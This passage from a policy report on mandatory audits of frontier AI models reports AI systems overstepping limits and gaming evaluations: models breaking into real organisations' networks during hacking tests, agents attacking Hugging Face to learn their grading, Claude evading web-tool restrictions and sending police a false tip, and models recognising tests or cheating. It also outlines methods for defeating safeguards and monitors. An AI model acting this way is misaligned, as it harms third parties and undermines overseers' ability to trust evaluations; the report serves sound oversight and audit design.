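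On 11 July, Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 had reached the public and that Washington had lifted export controls on Fable. The Anthropic case shows that the government had stronger tools than a voluntary review. It also makes later reviews harder to regard as purely voluntary, since a company deciding whether to take part would remember what happened in June.

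Officials finished the framework by their 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). Three days later, they went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a few others, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

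Outsiders know about the rules from people briefed on those meetings. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) cites them as saying that during the 30 days the framework limits employees' access to the model, keeps it in a high-security environment and requires detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review. The framework does not cover open models, including Chinese ones. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) notes that the Chinese models seem to worry Washington most.

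Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model shows most accurately what customers will get. But it leaves little time to fix problems, and the developer may already have used the model internally for months.

The White House had not published the framework by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026) listed which models the framework covers as an unanswered question. The secrecy could reduce participation because companies that officials did not brief may not know enough to opt in, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

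Outsiders therefore cannot judge whether the 30-day window works. The administration could fix much of this without revealing any secret tests by publishing how many models it reviewed, how many days each review took, and how often developers made changes as a result.

### How much an audit can establish

How long an audit takes depends on how much it is supposed to establish. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of models or data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. Auditors can't assess all four in the month before a release. They can test for misuse then, but they can only observe addiction once people are using the product.

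The same paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much readers can trust an audit. They range from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor.

| Level | Scope | Access and time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system | Relies heavily on what the company provides; a limited period | Depends on the company's information being accurate |
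| AAL-2 | The system and the company's wider risks | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's word; more time | Higher, though deception remains possible |
| AAL-3 | All the relevant systems, processes and risks | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions; longer still | High, but short of excluding serious deception |
| AAL-4 | As for AAL-3 | Deep enough to check what the company says; continuous | Can rule out deception that would change the conclusions |

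Access at each level should be proportional to the confidence readers want. It can include the model's internals, training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, and interviews with staff.

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They recommend it for frontier AI generally, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4, for technical and organisational reasons. A lawmaker who demanded certainty that a developer was hiding nothing would be demanding an AAL-4 audit.

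A 30-day window before release looks realistic for AAL-1. The company-wide part of AAL-2 would be hard to fit into the same month, but auditors could do it on a regular schedule and update it before each release. The levels would also stop a developer from advertising a quick test as a thorough audit, if the law required auditors to print the level on the first page of their reports.

### Events that should trigger a new audit

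Every audit finding rests on assumptions, so the auditor can list what would invalidate it. A report might conclude that a model cannot carry out a serious cyberattack as long as it has no internet access and the developer keeps a certain filter on. If the developer then gives the model a web browser, the finding no longer applies. Brundage and colleagues want findings to expire automatically in such cases. This would work better than a fixed expiry date, since one finding may hold for a year if the model doesn't change, while another lasts only a week.

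A law would still need a minimum list of triggers that apply to everyone, because an auditor cannot anticipate every change. A workable list might look like this.

| Event | When it counts | What to examine |
|---|---|---|
| New model | It scores above the level that calls for an outside audit | The whole model, or its differences from a model that auditors have examined fully |
| Substantial modification | It raises a dangerous ability by more than a set amount, or weakens a safeguard | The changed ability and every safeguard that relied on the old result |
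| Release of weights | Before publication, because nobody can recall them | What the model can do without its safeguards |
| New tools | The model can newly browse, run code, spend money or direct other agents | The dangerous tasks again, with the tools attached |
| Serious incident | Someone steals weights, the developer loses control of the model, or the model causes severe harm or deceives the staff who monitor it | The cause, and whether other models share it |
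| Internal use | Before staff give a highly capable model broad access to the company's systems | The limits on the model and the monitoring of what it does |

The FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to define a substantial modification. The bill defines it as a change that "necessitates" an assessment of catastrophic risk. This is circular, because someone has to assess the risk to know whether an assessment is needed. The Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to write better criteria. A measured rise in a test score would be a good criterion, since a developer can rerun a short test in a day. Even with better criteria, the bill would not require a new audit after a substantial modification.

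Some useful triggers for an audit are unrelated to the model. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* suggests starting an extra audit when monitoring logs show anomalies or when a company deploys a model without the required safety approvals. An auditor can easily check for a missing approval, which may reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

The law should require developers to report incidents soon enough for auditors to reach the evidence before it disappears. The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that the European Code allows between two and 15 days depending on severity. None of these deadlines involves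 an auditor. Charnock and colleagues argue that signing an access agreement before an incident would save days of negotiation afterwards.

### Internal use begins before release

Anthropic's staff got access to an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April. A 30-day review ending on the announcement date would have begun on 8 March, when staff had already had access for 12 days. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before release, so staff would already have been using it for about five months when the same review began.

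The timing matters because internal models can do damage that a later audit cannot undo. Delaney and colleagues point out that these models often have access to training infrastructure, security controls and the weights of other models. Some lack the usual safeguards because staff need versions that follow every instruction. Such a model could sabotage the training of its successor or help someone copy the weights. An auditor who discovered the copying a month before release could delay the product, but someone else would still have the weights.

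Existing rules rely mainly on the developer's own account. California and New York require large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that the EU Code requires signatories to describe in their reports how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Mythos Preview's internal phase lasted less than half a quarter, so a quarterly summary could arrive after such a phase had ended. Tying reports to specific events would work better than a fixed schedule. Delaney and colleagues want a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally.

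Charnock and colleagues go further and recommend keeping evaluators inside the company continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. American banks, nuclear plants and slaughterhouses already have resident inspectors. Evaluators could test partly trained versions of a model while the main training run continues, so their work need not delay the release. But evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for a year may become reluctant to embarrass them. Rotating the evaluators would help, though each new one would need time to learn the systems.

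An audit conducted before a highly capable model gets broad internal access could be shorter than the pre-release audit and focus on containment and monitoring. It would not need to examine the filters for public users, which the developer may not have built yet.

### Four releases in seven weeks

Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, as the independent tester Artificial Analysis noted that month in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*. Gemini 4 Carbon was available to selected users by 28 October. The calendar below uses those two dates, assumes the other two models came out on 30 September and 14 October, and gives each model a 30-day review ending the day before its release.

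| Model | Release | Review |
|---|---|---|
| First model | 30 September (assumed) | 31 August to 29 September |
| Second model | 14 October (assumed) | 14 September to 13 October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 28 September to 27 October |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 19 October to 17 November |

The four reviews span 79 days. At least two run at the same time on 39 of those days, and three overlap on 28 and 29 September. Under the 90-day review period in the May draft, all four would have been open at once for 41 days. Under the 14-day period that some in the industry wanted, none would have overlapped.

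Overlapping reviews need more auditors but don't have to reduce the number of releases. A review delays a release only by the time it runs past the developer's own final testing. METR, for instance, had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release. A 30-day review starting on the same day would have delayed the release by about nine days.

Staffing the audits is harder. If a full audit takes eight people six weeks, or 48 person-weeks, finishing it in 30 days would take about 11 people. Four full audits for one developer would take 192 person-weeks and need about 34 people at the busiest point.

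If auditors examined the first model fully and only the changes in the other three, and each review of changes took 12 person-weeks, the total would fall to 84 person-weeks and the peak to about 17 people. But models that share a name can differ a lot. Carbon scored nine points higher than its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon, on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, and a gain that large should require a full audit. Two full audits and two reviews of changes would take 120 person-weeks, with a peak of about 25 people, and would still save more than a third of the work.

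If the first audit misses a flaw that every model in the family shares, later reviews that cover only the changes will probably miss it too. Repeating the full audit would reduce this risk. Suppose a full audit has a 20% chance of missing such a flaw. If a second full audit were fully independent of the first, the chance that both miss it would be 4%. With only a review of changes, the chance might stay close to 20%. Real audits use similar methods and are never fully independent, so a second one would help less than this.

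On this calendar, the second model's review begins on 14 September, more than two weeks before the first model's audit ends, so the auditor would have only incomplete findings on the first model to compare with the second. Using the same team for both audits would help, and so would holding back the second report until the first is final.

The auditor also depends on the developer for the list of changes, and a developer may leave out one that seems trivial. To guard against this, the auditor could rerun a small random selection of the old tests on every new model, including tests of abilities that nobody expected to change. It should compare the results with those of the last fully audited model, since small gains can add up. A full audit could become compulsory once the total gain passed a set limit, or after a year even if it had not.

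## Testing the model and judging the developer's evidence

Auditors have to turn a general worry, such as a new model helping someone build a weapon, into questions they can test. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice has detailed rules on how to do this. The FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill, would leave the methods to each licensed auditor. No law required any of the outside reviews described below.

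### Listing harms and setting thresholds

The Code names four risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer then writes scenarios for how each harm could happen. A useful scenario is specific enough to test, unlike "the model helps make a biological weapon". It specifies the attacker's training and equipment, and the stages where such people usually fail. Testers can then find out whether the model gets such a person past those stages.

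| Risk | Example scenario | Testing capability | Testing safeguards | Testing tendencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Someone without laboratory training tries to make a pathogen | Novices attempt harmless stand-in tasks, with and without the model | Experts try to get help that the model should refuse | Less relevant, since the danger comes from the user |
| Cyber | A small criminal group attacks a hospital's network | The model attacks practice networks that the testers own | Experts try to get past refusals, filters and account checks | Whether the model keeps to the targets it was given |
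| Loss of control | A model in internal use copies its own weights or sabotages research | The model attempts long software and research tasks, and tries to evade a monitor when told to | Testers check whether the monitor catches it | Whether it does such things without being told to |

Each scenario needs a threshold, the result at which the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. Samwald and colleagues ask for measurable "tiers" based mainly on capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. The unreached tier then serves as a warning threshold for the next model. The developer should fix its thresholds before testing starts, because a company that has already seen a score of 62% can set the threshold at 70%.

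The Code also requires a safety margin to allow for weak tests, later improvements to the model and safeguards that attackers get around. Chance alone is reason enough for a margin. For example, a model might solve 25 of 50 hacking tasks when the threshold is 60%. If the tasks are a fair sample of the ability, the 95% range around that score is about 36% to 64%, so the auditor can't conclude that the model is below the threshold. If the model solved 100 of 200 tasks, the range would be about 43% to 57%, which would put it below the threshold, though not by much.

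### Bringing out the model's full ability

A model's score depends on how testers word the task, which tools they connect, how long they let the model work and how many attempts they allow. Elicitation is the effort to bring out everything a model can do. A determined attacker will make that effort, so a tester who doesn't will make the model look safer than it is.

Suppose a model succeeds at a certain attack in 15% of attempts. A tester who allows one attempt will probably record a failure. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes ten has a chance of at least one success of

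1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%.

Refusals can also hide ability. A model that refuses to answer a virology question scores zero, the same as a model that can't answer it, but the first becomes dangerous once someone gets around the refusal. Capability testers therefore need a version without refusal training, which developers call a "helpful-only" model.

The Code covers both problems. Signatories must be as skilled at eliciting the model's capabilities as the attackers in their scenarios, and must give the model the kinds of tools it will have in real products. Evaluation teams should get secure access to the version with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to the model's written reasoning and measurements of its internal workings. They should also get the relevant training data, earlier test results, enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers who can find bugs that lower the scores.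 These rules apply to both the developer's own testers and outsiders.

The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. That is four weeks, which would barely fit into the 30-day maximum in the American executive order. But the figure is an example rather than a minimum, and much of the surrounding text relies on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate", which the developer is the first to interpret.

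The Code also sets scientific standards for tests, which must measure accurately under their own conditions, produce results that carry over to the real world, and be reproducible by other researchers. Developers must include some open-ended testing to look for capabilities nobody thought to list. They must also send the AI Office at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A bug that spoils half the runs will usually show up in five examples, but there is a 59% chance that one that spoils a tenth of them won't. The AI Office can ask for more examples, and it probably should whenever a result is close to a threshold.

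Biological tests are especially slow because the most informative ones involve people. In an uplift study, one group of novices works with the model and another has only ordinary sources such as web search. Suppose 12 of 40 people with the model finish a stand-in task, compared with 8 of 40 without it. The model appears to add ten percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a nine-point loss to a 29-point gain. A developer might accurately describe this as "no statistically significant uplift", but it shouldn't reassure anyone, because the study hasn't ruled out a large gain.

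In practice, evaluations before release have often been modest. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by sending it tasks over the internet, with a little extra information from the company. METR used 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to find an upper limit on the model's ability quickly. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had tried had failed, though it sometimes misread subtle instructions. On a separate research task, it chose poor measures of success.

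METR could not establish the upper limit because it did not have enough hard tasks ready. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident assessment would need more time, tests and information from the developer. METR was candid about how limited its examination was. A mandatory scheme should treat such a result as incomplete rather than as a pass.

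Public institutes have also used small sets of tasks. The American and British institutes tested OpenAI's o1 model before its release in December 2024 and published the results as *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. In the American institute's cyber tests, o1 solved 18 of 40 hacking exercises (45%), while the best of the other models tested solved 14 (35%). Chance could explain that gap. The exercises were also public, so solutions could have been in the models' training data.

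### Testing safeguards

Testers next switch the safeguards back on and try to defeat them. They might disguise a harmful request, break it into innocent-looking parts or spread it over several accounts. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model, the testers should check whether fine-tuning removes its refusals. The Code requires more thorough tests when the case for release depends more heavily on the safeguards.

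Suppose the testers make n attempts and the safeguards hold every time. If the true failure rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small values of p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3 / n.

If 300 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. The safeguards may be perfect, but the result is also compatible with up to about 10,000 failures in a million uses.

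| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | About 10% | About 100,000 |
| 300 | About 1% | About 10,000 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | About 0.0001% | About 1 |

Even these bounds are too low when the trials resemble one another. Testers often run each of 30 prompts ten times, which gives 300 results from only 30 different ideas. A standard correction divides the number of trials, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of times each prompt is run and ρ measures how closely repeats of the same prompt agree, from 0 for no connection to 1 for identical results. If ρ is 0.5, the 300 trials count as about 55 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

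The larger problem is that the formula assumes the trials are a random sample of real use, whereas attackers look for whatever works, try again after each refusal and pass on what they learn. At a 1% success rate per attempt, an attacker who makes 300 independent attempts has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. If that person then publishes the method, the next thousand people may succeed almost every time until the developer blocks it, and the testers' failure rate would be of very little use in predicting this.

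A more useful measure for catastrophic misuse is how much skilled work it takes to find a way past the safeguards. An auditor could hire several expert teams, give each a week and record how long the safeguards last. Even if ten independent teams all fail, the upper bound on the share of similar teams that would succeed is still 26%, and a team with three months might succeed where those with a week did not.

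The Code's rules on protecting models from theft describe an outside attacker as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. That definition concerns break-ins rather than misuse, but a scenario about organised criminals might reasonably assume similar resources. Two testers working for a week would be a poor imitation of such a group, though telling them how the filters work can make up some of the difference.

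### Testing the model's own tendencies

Loss of control could happen without a malicious user, so auditors also have to test what a model does on its own initiative. They give it a task in which it could deceive its supervisors, cheat or exceed its permissions, and see whether it does. They can also read the model's written reasoning and search records of its behavior in ordinary internal use.

The UK AI Security Institute found such behaviour in 2026 while testing Mythos 5's hacking ability. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, an exercise known as capture the flag. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards used in Anthropic's general releases were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise's intended scope in nine of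 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The institute published its own report on 4 August and no longer enables internet access as standard.

Nine out of 43 is 21%, with a 95% range of about 11% to 35% under those conditions. At that rate, an evaluator who stopped after ten runs would have had about a one-in-ten chance of seeing nothing wrong. The figure doesn't measure how often Mythos 5 would misbehave in a customer's office, where the task and the safeguards would be different. But it shows why an auditor should read what happened in each run instead of recording only whether the model got the data.

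Tests of a model's tendencies can be unreliable because the model may recognise that it is being tested. Anthropic left the full results of one set of tests out of its October 2025 system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, the document it published about the model at release. According to the company's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the model had often written that it was probably in a test, and the tests were all variations on three scenarios, so Anthropic did not trust the model's behaviour to be representative of real situations.

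When a model recognises that a scenario is a test, more trials don't help, because even three thousand clean runs could show only that it behaves well when tested. Auditors can make the scenarios more realistic, base them on real work, or compare how the model behaves when its reasoning mentions a test and when it doesn't. The comparison fails if the model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning, as Anthropic suspected Haiku 4.5 could.

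A model may also underperform on purpose in a capability test. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 before release, it had an AI system review the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" about whether anything could make the results misleading. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the review suggested that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming deliberately, and it caught many cases of the model cheating. These methods depend on the written reasoning reflecting what the model is doing and on the developer answering honestly, and an auditor can't take either for granted.

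In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) thinks that talk of "auditing" is premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could cleanly verify. She is right about loss of control, and auditors should say so in their reports. The criticism applies less to cyberattacks, where testers can at least see whether a model got into a practice network.

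### Reviewing the developer's evidence

An auditor with a few weeks can't repeat months of internal work, so it will have to rely heavily on the developer's own tests. It has to check that those tests took place as described, that they support the developer's claims, and that nothing important is missing. To learn what the documents leave out, the auditor should interview the people who ran the tests, without their managers present. It should ask which results surprised them and whether anyone cut a test short, then compare their answers with the logs.

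Anthropic tried a version of this in 2025, when it wrote a report arguing that the risk from misalignment was very low. A model is misaligned if it has tendencies its developer did not intend, such as deceiving its supervisors. A separate team inside the company checked the facts and wrote a critique. METR received an unredacted version and could question many parts of the company directly. Both reviewers disputed some details but accepted the conclusion, according to the talk *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*.

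In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using non-public material from the company, outside research and METR's own earlier measurements of the model (METR, 2026). Although METR hadn't made those measurements for the review, it could check Anthropic's claims against them, which an auditor that sees only the developer's material can't do.

#### A sound conclusion with weak evidence

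In May, METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report that covers AI automating research. Anthropic had concluded that there was a very low risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish it.

Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey revealed little because it had few respondents, coarse questions and a framing that might have influenced the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", an error that can matter in a small survey and that a reader who saw only the summary would not have found. METR added that Anthropic's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

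METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied on the report alone. It was reassured by evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6's release, including its own tests and the absence of any public report of the model automating an important field. An auditor working before release would have lacked most of that evidence and would have had to run more tests, ask for better evidence or report that the developer had not proved its case.

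METR published two versions of this review, one of the report as METR had received it and one that allowed for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. METR recommended that readers use the first. A mandatory scheme should also keep both versions, because a regulator that sees only the corrected report will not learn how good the developer's unaided work is.

#### The October 2026 review

METR's October 2026 review is a useful example for auditors because it separates the size of the risk from the quality of the argument. METR examined the part of Anthropic's August risk report on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from such misalignment was low as of July.

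Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds that case by claiming that the company's models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment it knew about would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour was very unlikely to have escaped notice. If a model were severely misaligned in this way, Anthropic thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The company also listed weaknesses in its case, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

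*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the internal version of the report. The reviewers ran no new tests and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the text, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after hearing the company's comments but did not change its conclusions. Anthropic has since announced deeper access for independent evaluators, and the reviewers expect different terms in future.

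The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

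The reason for the agreement matters more than the agreement. A model that cannot carry out complicated sabotage is fairly safe whatever its tendencies, but this argument will stop holding as models improve. If the next model is capable enough, the developer will have to show that its training worked or that its safeguards would hold, which were the parts METR found weak. An auditor who reported only "risk: low" would hide this from the regulator.

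The three reviewers assessed only one document, so they couldn't establish whether Anthropic had run its tests properly, and better evidence may have existed elsewhere in the company. Their review came out about three months after the date it assessed, so it shows how an outsider can judge a safety argument but not how to do so before a release.

METR had much more access when it reviewed the same report's section on automated research, because Anthropic gave it a private version and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold in July, and that the report understated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The two reviews covered different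 subjects, so the sharper disagreement may not be due to the extra access. Still, an outsider would struggle to judge the pace of a company's research from the company's own report.

Drawing on its experience, METR (2026) argued in its June 2026 progress report that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for misalignment than the usual practice of assessing each model at public release. This argument supports scheduled reviews of monitoring and internal use, but it is a weaker objection to testing a new model for biological or cyber misuse before release.

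### Changed models, leaked tests and real targets

**The released model may differ from the tested one.** Developers often keep training a model while outsiders examine it, and they may adjust its filters until the day of release. The auditor can have the developer record a digital fingerprint of the tested weights, a short code that changes if any weight does. The auditor can then compare it with the fingerprint of the released version. This comparison would not reveal changes to the model's filters, its tools or the developer's standing instructions, but rerunning a random sample of the tests on the complete product would catch some of them. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the auditor should treat the difference as a new finding, even if the developer considers the update minor.

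**Test material can get into the training data.** In a capability test, a model that has seen the answers looks more dangerous than it is, which wastes the auditor's time but does little other harm. In a test of safeguards or tendencies, the model can look safer than it is, because training has taught it the right response to those particular situations. Cotra notes that it is hard to tell whether companies' training has just taught models to game the published alignment tests.

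The Code recommends keeping test and training data apart and respecting "canary strings", unique pieces of text that mark a document as test material so that developers can filter it out. It also bars developers from storing or analysing what outside evaluators send to the model, or the model's replies, without the evaluators' permission. Auditors should also hold back some new tests for each model. If a model does much better on old tests than on new ones of similar difficulty, the old results are suspect.

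**Tests can reach real systems**, as happened repeatedly in 2026. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking exercises run with Irregular, an outside testing company. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access.

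Anthropic found these incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, the records of individual test runs. That search missed a set of runs that had also been online. Preparing for an outside review exposed the omission. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company noticed the missed runs and found a fourth incident, dating from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

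Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000. If each incident involved a single run, an auditor making 300 runs under the same conditions would have had less than a 1% chance of encountering one. The British institute saw unsanctioned actions in a fifth of its runs, but it had deliberately connected the model to the internet and counted a wider range of behaviour. Both figures depend on how the model was tested and what was counted, so an auditor should never report such a rate without describing the conditions.

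The October disclosure covered more ordinary work. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic informed the agencies and the White House.

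IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It had seen no such person. Anthropic considers the October cases much less severe than the break-ins and says they had minimal real-world impact. That seems fair for the cases it has found so far, though a false tip in a murder inquiry could have seriously harmed someone if the police had believed it.

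OpenAI had similar trouble with the Hugging Face break-in. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that hundreds of OpenAI's agents got onto the internet during an evaluation and attacked Hugging Face's systems to find out how they were being graded. This harms the test as well as the victim, because a model that finds out how it is graded can score well without having the ability being tested.

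In response, Anthropic built a filter that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs and alerts a person, according to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026). These measures make testing safer but less realistic. A model that will browse the web for customers may behave differently on a handful of copied pages, and it may identify the copies as part of a test. Auditors can build better imitations or allow access to a short list of sites whose owners have agreed, but they will lose some realism either way.

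After the July incidents, Anthropic also paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). This was a responsible decision, but it shows how an accident can remove outside scrutiny when people have most reason to want it. Under a mandatory scheme, a pause in testing should suspend any time limit on the audit, so that a developer cannot release a model because the audit was interrupted.

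Auditors can also cause such accidents. Before the first run, the tester and the developer should agree in writing who is responsible for isolating the test environment. Someone should then check from inside the environment that the model can't reach an outside computer that the testers own. A person or an automatic monitor should watch the runs live and be able to stop them. The contract should also specify who tells the victims and who pays if something goes wrong.

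### Writing the conclusion

The auditor has to report separately on how large the risk is and whether the developer's evidence establishes that, as METR's reviews did. For each scenario, the report should give the result, the test conditions, the range of uncertainty and the changes that would invalidate the finding. The Code similarly requires developers to explain to the AI Office why the risks are acceptable and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that explanation. It lets them express a risk as a score, a grid of likelihood and severity, or a probability distribution. A probability is easier to check against later events than a word such as "moderate", which two auditors may understand differently, but a range is better than a precise figure that the evidence doesn't support.

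A finding on cyber risk might read roughly like this. Without refusals and with the listed tools, the model completed none of 60 independent tasks modelled on breaking into a defended company network, which puts the upper bound on its success rate at such tasks at about 5%. The auditors think it unlikely (5% to 15%) that a skilled criminal group could get the model to break into such a network within six months. They did not test several copies of the model working together. The finding no longer applies if the developer trains the model further on hacking or lets it direct other agents.

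The 5% bound comes from the arithmetic, but the 5% to 15% range is a judgement that accounts for how well the tasks resemble real networks and how much better the criminals might be at elicitation. The report should make this distinction clear. It should also record disagreements within the audit team instead of just averaging their estimates. If the biologist puts a risk at 1% and the safeguards specialist puts it at 20%, the regulator needs to know what they disagree about and which test might settle it.

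## Giving auditors access without exposing the model

Developers have good reason to restrict the access that thorough testing requires. A version of the model without refusals is useful to auditors but also to criminals, and nobody can recall a stolen copy of the weights. But a developer that wants to avoid scrutiny can also use security as an excuse. An audit law therefore has to specify what auditors may see, how they must protect it, and what happens when they and the developer disagree.

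### What needs protection, and from whom

A model with 500 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. It could be copied in about 13 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Training methods can leak even if no files are copied, because an auditor can remember which mix of data worked best or how the developer generates synthetic text.

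Auditors may also see customers' conversations, if they check how people use a model, and release plans that could move a company's share price. Their findings can be dangerous too, because a report showing that a model can help make a pathogen may include instructions for making it.

The auditor also has to protect its test questions, which lose their value once they get into training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked test material in roughly half of the 31 models examined.

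Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, rank the threats by the attacker's resources and by how much intent each threat requires. Their examples range from someone accidentally posting an access key online to government spies breaking into the evaluator's systems. Costly defences against spies do little good if an evaluator leaves its passwords in an unsecured folder.

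The regulator is also a target, since it may hold reports on every developer in one place. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators who work for several companies may also pass know-how from one to another without meaning to. An auditor who asks one company why it hasn't tried a certain safeguard may reveal that a competitor has.

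Even the model under test can cause a breach. Britain's AI Security Institute discovered that agents had gone beyond its hacking exercise in July 2026 because its security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems, according to its *Incident Report*. The institute contained the incident within about an hour and paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. By 1 October it had added live monitoring and could resume most of its work, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

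### Six levels of access

Evaluators usually distinguish black-box access, which lets them only send inputs and read outputs, from white-box access, which gives them access to the model's internals. A regulator needs finer distinctions, because the benefits and dangers change with each level of access.

| Access | What the auditor can newly establish | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | Whether the product gives dangerous help, and some ways past its refusals | The abilities of an unreleased model |
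| Queries with safeguards removed | What the model can do once someone defeats its refusals and filters | Dangerous answers, and use of the unguarded model by an intruder or a rogue auditor |
| Output probabilities | How likely a rare answer is, without waiting for it to appear | Details of the model's design |
| Fine-tuning through an interface | What a little extra training would bring out | A recipe for removing the safeguards |
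| White-box inspection on the developer's machines | Hidden triggers, and whether the model's internal signals match what it writes | The architecture and possibly some of the weights |
| Custody of the weights | The result of any test, at any time, without the developer's help or knowledge | The whole model, permanently |

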